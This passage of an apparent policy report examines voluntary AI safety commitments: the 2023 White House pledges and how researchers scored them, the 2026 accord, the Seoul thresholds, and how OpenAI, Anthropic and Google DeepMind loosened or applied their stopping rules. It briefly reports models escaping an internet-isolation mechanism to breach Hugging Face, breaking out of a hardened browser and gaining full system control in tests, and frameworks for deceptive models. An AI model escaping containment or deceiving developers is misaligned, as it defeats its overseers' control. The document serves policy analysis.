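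A trade association is badly placed to penalize its own members. King and Lenox point out that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

The pollution studies provide much less evidence about how a race between companies affects whether they keep their promises. A chemical company that installs a filter pays for it but doesn't usually lose its market as a result, as an AI company that pauses might. If companies often failed to keep pollution promises that put little of their business at risk, there is little reason to expect them to keep AI promises that put much more at risk without stronger enforcement. On the other hand, a famous AI company whose promises journalists watch closely has more to lose from a breach than a little-known chemical firm whose emissions appear in a government database.

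The methods don't transfer easily to AI either. Economists used data on more than 3,000 plants, many of them outside the code, to detect a 16% difference in pollution. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, most have some kind of safety policy, and the harm that worries people most is a rare disaster rather than something that can be totaled each year. A company could take a serious risk for years without it showing up in the statistics.

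Researchers could also check the chemical companies' claims because the law required every large polluter to report its emissions. By contrast, the US Department of Energy let companies choose whether to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Vidovic and Khanna cite a study by Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon which found that companies disclosed selectively. According to Griffiths and colleagues' summary of the same study, participants' total emissions rose while non-participants' fell. Anyone who judges AI companies by the safety results they choose to publish risks being misled in the same way.

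## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight safety promises to President Biden's White House, the first major promises that leading AI companies had made to a government. Like the companies that volunteered their greenhouse gas figures, the signatories could decide how much to reveal about what they did next.

### Eight loosely worded promises

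The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, a chatbot start-up (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023, which is the original text). Eight more joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple followed in July 2024.

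| Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, meaning that people inside and outside the company try to make them misbehave | What to do if a model fails |
| 2. "Work toward" sharing information about risks with companies and governments | How much to share, and when |
| 3. "Invest in" protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | How strong the protection must be |
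| 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying bounties | Which flaws qualify |
| 5. Develop ways to tell whether AI made a sound or image | How reliable they must be |
| 6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and risks of significant new models | Which dangerous abilities are safe to disclose |
| 7. "Prioritize" research on risks to society | What counts as priority |
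| 8. Build frontier AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Almost everything |

The red-teaming commitment comes closest to a restraint. Companies agreed to pay particular attention to whether a model lowers the barriers to building biological weapons, helps with hacking or can copy itself. The preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before release, but under the commitment itself a company could find that a model does all three and still release it. The eighth promise is the opposite of a pause, since a company keeps it by deploying more frontier AI.

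The promises about particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, the promises covered nearly every later flagship model. But if the frontier advanced with each new leading model, a company slightly behind the leader could release a new flagship without red-teaming it and still keep its promise. The September version prevented this by covering any model more powerful than the signing company's best existing model.

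The companies also said they intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the promises arguably still apply in December 2026. But the text doesn't specify whose regulations count. A company that wanted to drop its promises could argue that California's disclosure law or the EU's AI Act had ended them.

### Scoring sixteen companies

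Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the original wording, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis didn't count, nor did anything published after 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

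Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, citing a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. Trained readers with the same documents therefore often disagreed about whether a company had kept its commitments, and the researchers attribute much of this to the ambiguity of the commitments.

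| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

The results section of the published paper gives an overall average of 53.3%, but the abstract gives 54% and other versions give 52% or 53%. Adobe's score is probably a misprint, because the averages for the September group and for all 16 companies are correct only if Adobe scored 50%. OpenAI, the highest scorer, satisfied 25 indicators, and Apple, the lowest, satisfied four.

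Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, so this is one of the more important promises. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, and no company satisfied all three. The average was 17%. The results section gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if only five companies scored above zero and none satisfied more than two indicators. Some of the zeros are less alarming because several signatories build few models of their own, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models.

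The highest average score, 92.2% for identifying AI-made sounds and images, overstates how well the companies did. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and Wang and colleagues gave them the points anyway. Four of Palantir's eleven points appear to have come this way. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was still 83.9%, higher than for any other commitment.

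The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other companies. Membership helped a company earn the point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, but that point adds only 3.3 percentage points to a score, so it explains little of the gap.

### One indicator, step by step

The seventh commitment includes a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a company's products. The White House never defined "empower". Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether each company's documents identified such a team, and whether they showed that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both.

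Only Google and Inflection passed. Their documents described safety assessments as part of preparing a model for launch, and described a full range of tools their teams could use to block malicious users. OpenAI failed despite having the highest total. It may well have had a capable team, but its documents didn't show the team's resources or authority clearly enough to satisfy the researchers.

Inflection's pass is odder, because Microsoft had hired most of the company's staff in March 2024, nine months before the cutoff. A document that accurately described a team's powers when it was written can stay online after the team has changed greatly. The indicator tests whether a company described an empowered team, and only someone inside the company could say whether that team ever stopped a launch.

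### What a disclosure score can show

Because a company gets no credit for actions it doesn't document, a more careful company can score lower than a less careful one. Suppose one company does 24 of the 30 things and documents 12 of them, while another does 15 and documents them all. The first scores 40% and the second 50%. The first could raise its score to 80% by documenting the other 12 on its website.

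Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to publish details, since describing how it guards its model weights could help a thief, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

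Silence matters more if the question is whether outsiders should rely on a promise. A company that secretly protects its weights is safer than one that doesn't, but outsiders can't tell the two apart and wouldn't know if the protection stopped. The 11 companies with zeros gave the public no evidence that they had kept their promise on weights, which is a failure of credibility even if some of them had excellent security.

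A high score, meanwhile, doesn't show that the promise changed anything. Unlike the economists who studied the chemical industry, Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. Scores for companies that never signed, such as xAI or the French company Mistral, would have provided a comparison. Their automated search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so it could find work that began months before the promises. For Apple, it covered the 18 months before the company signed.

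The early signatories' higher scores are therefore weak evidence that signing made companies safer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's existing business practices fit the commitments better. This is the selection problem again, since the White House started with the companies whose practices were closest to its list.

The scoring also ignored contradictory behavior. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose this approach to treat every company alike, and they question whether promises this broad mean much.

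### Did companies keep the convenient promises?

The scores only partly fit the cynical expectation that companies would keep the promises that helped their business and neglect the others.

| Promise | Companies that documented it | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 of 16 | Strong, since this advertises the model |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 | Some, since a warning may shift blame to the user |
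| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Mixed |
| Red-team for every risk on the White House's list | 2 of 16 | Weak, since it costs money and may produce bad news |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 | Weak |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 | Strong in doing it, weak in describing it |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | Some, since it is cheap and good publicity |

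The first five rows fit the cynic's view. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the perfect score on capabilities to market forces. The last row doesn't fit, because a public education program costs little and makes the company that pays for it look good, yet none of the 16 companies satisfied the researchers.

Insider threats are the most informative case. Model weights are among a company's most valuable property, so it has a strong interest in stopping employees from stealing them. Yet only Anthropic documented an insider threat program. The other 15 companies may have been neglecting their own interests, but more plausibly, several had programs and saw no benefit in describing them. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that companies publish what suits them. Public documents can't establish whether they also do only what suits them.

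### What other checks found

In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the companies made the same promises, independent researcher Zack Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid bounties for reports of flaws but excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought such a program still arguably complied because the commitment's wording was so vague. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the White House text mentions. Meta replied that it tested for related hacking abilities.

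The two outside checks conflict on OpenAI's bounty program, which falls under one of the more concrete commitments. Stein-Perlman said in 2024 that the program excluded problems with OpenAI's models, although the commitment covered them. Wang and colleagues, using documents up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI both points for bounties. OpenAI may have changed the program in between, or Wang and colleagues may have read the commitment more generously.

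Similar difficulties arose after 27 technology companies signed an accord at a security conference in Munich in February 2024, agreeing to eight commitments on deceptive AI content in elections. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, examined three occasions on which the companies could report their progress. About 85% gave some information in response to a letter from Senator Mark Warner. Although the companies had promised transparency, fewer than half contributed to an update on the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center's own request.

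Across the three occasions, the companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. That figure measures which subjects a company mentioned when asked, so it isn't comparable with the 53.3% for the White House promises. The Brennan Center rated the answers separately for detail and accepted the companies' claims without checking them. It was stricter than Wang and colleagues in one respect, marking a commitment "not applicable" when it didn't suit a company's business instead of counting it as kept.

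Companies that had made the same promises were about twice as likely to answer a senator on the intelligence committee as to answer a nonprofit, which is useful to know when planning a future check. The senator could call hearings or write a bill, while the nonprofit could only publish a critical article.

### When the administration changed

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. He did not cancel the companies' promises, and some companies said they still stood by them. On 28 January, Amazon (2025) told the Brennan Center that it continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments". Google had answered the same request on 17 January, listing many activities under each commitment.

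Google's reply shows how easily a company can answer a vague promise. Under the commitment on model weights, it wrote that it stored its models within its own infrastructure, with support from central security teams, and then described a coalition for security research. It also said its White House promises built on work it had started in 2014. That may well be true, but it is unclear how much of the list Google would have done without making the promises.

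In March 2025, TechCrunch reported a watchdog group's finding that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them. Removing the page didn't break the commitments, but it showed how little outsiders could monitor. There was no official register or reporting date, and the administration that had promised to remind companies of their responsibilities had left office.

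### The accord of September 2026

The next White House agreement was Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" was the term Trump had ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, were not among the six.

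The accord takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
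3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies. The signatories could therefore claim partial compliance on the day they signed. But existing controls had not always worked. In August, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet and then breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

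Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and the signatories accepted them whether or not that happens.

David Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, Basu reported. The accord partly supports him, since its signatories declared that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. But a company can accept responsibility without agreeing to pay for the harm it causes or to let anyone else judge how well it has done.

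Amodei signed too, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start", and *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (IANS, 2026) quotes him as describing an accord "that the whole industry could come to". The need for such wide agreement helps to explain why the accord is modest. Musk, Huang and Amodei disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a text that all three would sign could hardly go much further than the least worried of them wanted. Amodei's own September essay went much further.

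### Is the accord easier to check?

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Stage covered | Mainly public releases | Training and deployment |
| Outside check | Outside experts test models, but nobody checks the promises | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Who receives the findings | The public, through reports on new models | A committee of the company's own board |
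| Penalty | None | None |
| Relation to law | A "first step" toward binding obligations | Possible legislation at some later time |

The accord is better on the first two points. A company could satisfy most of the 2023 text while ignoring what a model did before release, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing. It is also fairly easy to check whether a company has an external auditor or a board committee, and much harder to decide whether it has "prioritized" something.

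Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them and allow the public to verify them, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing. The accord is worse on the third recommendation, because the auditor's findings go to the directors, who already have a duty to look after the company and don't have to publish them. If the same researchers scored the accord using public documents, they could probably confirm that the four layers existed but not that they worked.

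The accord's auditors, like the chemical industry's, lack a fixed standard of performance. Their job is more demanding because they must assess whether the controls work, but each company designs its own controls and can decide what counts as working. The regular meetings might produce a common standard. Until they do, two companies with very different levels of safety could both pass their audits.

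One unusually concrete promise in the accord is that the companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The owner of a hacked system outside the company may notice the breach, so the company can't count on keeping it secret. A violation of any commitment in the 2023 text would have been harder for an outsider to detect.

Neither agreement commits a company to slowing down. The fourth layer comes closest, because the board committee must make sure the company fixes the problems it finds, but training can continue in the meantime. The companies separately promised, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, to set thresholds at which they would stop.

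The biggest difference between the two texts may be the government pressure behind them. Biden's White House said it would pursue legislation, the kind of pressure with the best record in the studies of industry codes. Trump said AI companies should police themselves. The promises of 2023 were vaguer, but companies made them under stronger pressure, which disappeared within 18 months.

There is little evidence so far on whether the signatories have complied. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the accounting firm EY in early November, advised directors to oversee AI more actively but did not check the six companies' compliance. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't be credited to the accord, because both companies had promised them before they signed. After the White House's 31 December deadline for hiring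 external auditors, it will be clear which companies have one, but not what the auditors find. If the companies followed the six-month timetable that Wang and colleagues proposed, their first public reports would appear at the end of March 2027.

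## Capability thresholds and what happened as models reached them

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain how it would stay within them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not reduce the risk enough. Neither White House agreement specifies when a company should stop.

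The companies that made the Seoul promise had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their plans. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, released around then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. The promise makes no exception for a company whose rivals keep developing their models, but there is no penalty for breaking it, and each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can keep the promise by moving them.

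### From a named danger to a halt

Most frameworks follow the same sequence. The example here is the highest hacking threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which a model reached in 2026.

1. OpenAI names a danger. It tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.
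2. It sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model is Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.
3. It tests the model. Automated tests come first, with scores fixed in advance that suggest a threshold is near, and experts may then investigate further. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests, because a skilled attacker might get around the refusals.
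4. It applies safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. They have to deal both with malicious users and with a model that does harm on its own.
5. It stops if the safeguards fall short. For a model that is Critical for hacking, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that are good enough.

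A group of OpenAI's leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Test scores inform that decision but don't determine it. The group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which OpenAI doesn't define numerically. The company's top executives can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees those executives.

In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a model at its Critical capability threshold would need. It expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that threshold.

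### What companies promised about stopping

| Policy | Promise about stopping |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training of more powerful models if safeguards fall behind |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 | Do not train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay only under conditions that include being ahead of rivals |
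| OpenAI, December 2023 | Develop a model further only if its risk, after safeguards, is High or lower |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate standards |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | If safeguards are not ready, put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A hold is one possible part of the response |

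Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. The company originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

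Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, telling whether a model had passed a threshold had proved much harder than expected, so the company's warnings did not persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that judged the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had played a part.

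Anthropic considered keeping the promise nominally by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. To its credit, it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. In place of the promise, it now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In April 2026 it added a sentence saying it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, according to Anthropic's log of the policy's versions. Any company has that freedom, so the sentence gives outsiders no commitment to rely on.

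People still dispute how firm the original promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in exactly those terms more than a dozen times and had invited outsiders to hold the company to it. In Schelling's terms, the company got some of the benefit of an irrevocable commitment while it could still back out.

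OpenAI's 2025 revision was more mixed. The company made AI that accelerates AI research a separate category and called for safeguards against models that misbehave on their own. But it stopped tracking mass political persuasion as a risk, saying it would handle this through its usage rules, and moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further study. OpenAI said it needed tests it could run quickly because better models were arriving more often.

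Google DeepMind has broadened its framework while loosening its language about stopping. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The February 2025 version recommended how much security each level needs and added an approach to models that deceive their developers. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research. This was an improvement, given the incidents of 2026.

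### Competitor clauses

All three companies have at some point reserved the right to relax their safety measures if rivals do less. OpenAI's clause is the most carefully drafted. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

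The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but the floor it sets is the conduct of the most careless company able to build such a model. If every careful developer adopted the same clause, one reckless rival could lead them all to lower their standards to just above its own. And unlike the conditional promise that succeeded in Han and colleagues' simulations, the clause does not punish a company that cheats.

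Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group considers whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it weighs the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI has not promised to announce when this changes the outcome.

Google DeepMind's clause is shorter and looser. In February 2025 the company wrote that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. It did not define when a rival has fallen short or commit to disclosing that it has relied on the clause.

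Anthropic's exception for loosening its own safeguards has grown the most. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. By October 2024 a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that it admitted the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. In version 3.0 of its policy, the conduct of rivals became part of the main argument. Anthropic wrote that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe".

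Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* notes that a pause now depends on the judgment of the company's leaders. According to Time magazine's report on the rewrite, they must believe both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The earlier footnote required Anthropic to stop unless a rival misbehaved, but under version 3.0 it has no duty to stop unless it is ahead, and leads among American developers are short.

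There is a good argument for such conditions. As the example of a six-week delay showed, stopping alone can raise the total risk if the rival is much more dangerous or very close behind. A promise to pause regardless might also not be credible. But the clauses don't require companies to calculate whether pausing would raise the total risk. OpenAI's comes closest, with its condition about overall risk, but OpenAI makes the calculation itself. The company did not invoke the clause when one of its own models became Critical in 2026.

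### The thresholds of 2025

Models began to reach the lower thresholds in 2025, mostly for help with biological weapons. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, designed for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards included stronger protection for the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. Google DeepMind reported that versions of Gemini 2.5 had reached its early-warning levels for hacking and weapons.

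None of the three had established that its model had passed the threshold itself. Anthropic and OpenAI each said that they could no longer rule this out and would act as though their models had. Anthropic later explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that a model could help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies end.

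Companies were cautious in adding safeguards when they only suspected that a model had reached a threshold, and this suggests that the thresholds changed what they shipped. Anthropic says that the need to comply drove it to develop better classifiers. But it also says that the cost was reasonable, and the safeguards were ready when the models were. The events of 2025 therefore tested whether companies would add safeguards, but not whether a company would stop if its safeguards were late or too expensive.

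Anthropic also relaxed a security requirement shortly before declaring that it had met it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating the ASL-3 safeguards, it amended a footnote to the requirement. The footnote had excused the company from defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the amendment extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and few companies could stop a determined expert on their own staff.

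A larger omission was at the next level, ASL-4. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining it before training its first ASL-3 model, but in February 2026 the company acknowledged that the higher levels were still largely undefined.

### OpenAI's first Critical models

OpenAI's stopping rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical for hacking. It had reached that conclusion the night before, and said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

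Further testing removed most of the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and turned an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system into one with full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model and that its safeguards were now sufficient. It released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as the most capable OpenAI had ever broadly deployed. At first, only selected testers got its most advanced hacking abilities.

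OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development", but it did not do so in the plain sense of those words. It had stopped some training for two weeks, but it attributes that pause to the earlier incident in which other models broke into Hugging Face. It held back its largest training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, and continued smaller-scale work in the meantime.

OpenAI has a reasonable defense. The halt was to last only until it had specified adequate safeguards and standards, and it began applying stricter controls on the day it raised the alarm. It had also not yet determined that Astra was Critical. But its August and September posts describe new controls without stating the Critical standard they were supposed to meet. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the condition for resuming, because it never published that condition.

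OpenAI also gave no figure in advance for how much protection "sufficiently minimizes" the danger from a model that can break into well-defended systems, so whether Astra's safeguards do so is a matter of judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking, a large improvement on the 59% refused by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defenses back up the refusals, so not all of the remaining 8.5% would have succeeded.

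The order of events also differed from OpenAI's 2025 expectation that it would update its framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after the alarm, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. In September it still judged Astra by that framework. At the end of November it proposed requiring developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate at each new threshold, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

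The threshold still mattered. It led OpenAI to disclose an embarrassing uncertainty within a day, delay parts of its most important project, and accept the lasting expense of a new monitoring system, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as whatever it monitors. A company that did not take its framework seriously would not have done this. But the framework did not lead to a complete halt, and the public release came only 27 days after the alarm.

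A Critical rating was no longer new when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model is a version of Astra tuned for security work, and that OpenAI rates it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. In OpenAI's tests, it produced working attacks for 948 known flaws in the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

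The framework allowed the release of such a model but required safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk, both in development and on release. It lists limiting access to trusted users as one way to do this. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands. In practice, a Critical rating, which the framework reserved for threats "with no ready precedent", has so far meant tighter controls and narrower access to the most dangerous abilities.

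### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic reached its most consequential threshold, the one for AI-driven research, on the basis of a forecast. Under its policy, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the pace of progress also meets it, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Expecting such a doubling is enough to meet the threshold, even if Anthropic has not yet observed it.

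Anthropic disclosed the change in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, it admitted that this had already happened and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

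The day before, Anthropic had stated in a safety report that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research program. Allowing a forecast to count is also sensible, because a measured speed-up reflects research done months earlier, and a company that waits for proof may act too late. The evidence was close to the threshold in any case. METR, which had seen the full version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated from the report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

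Outsiders cannot examine the forecast because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The news came out in a share prospectus, perhaps because a company can be sued for misleading investors but not for being slow to update a voluntary policy.

Meeting the threshold had modest consequences. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for insider threats from people or models, and test more systematically whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". None of the plans involves stopping, and the policy did not require the postponement of pretraining that Amodei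 announced twenty days later.

Anthropic's 2025 policy would have been more demanding. It required safeguards beyond ASL-3 for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and the company had promised not to train or deploy such models without them. Since Anthropic had never fully defined those safeguards, it would have had to finish them quickly, revise the policy or pause. The comparison is imperfect, because the earlier threshold concerned what a model could do rather than what the company expected. But Anthropic removed the promise to pause when that promise was about to matter. In February 2026, two weeks before it published the rewrite, it had said that it was becoming difficult to rule out even the lower of its two thresholds for AI research.

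### Whether a company can bind itself with a rule it can rewrite

Critics conclude that a company that writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can amend the rule is constrained only for as long as it wants to be. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic has given up hard commitments in favor of arguments that it finds reasonable itself, and that it changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The May 2025 footnote supports his argument. Wildeford complains more broadly that companies tend to promise restraint when the public is watching and retreat when the market changes. His example is Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition.

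The company also decides who assesses its models. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't verify which account is correct, although the reliability of every rating depends on it.

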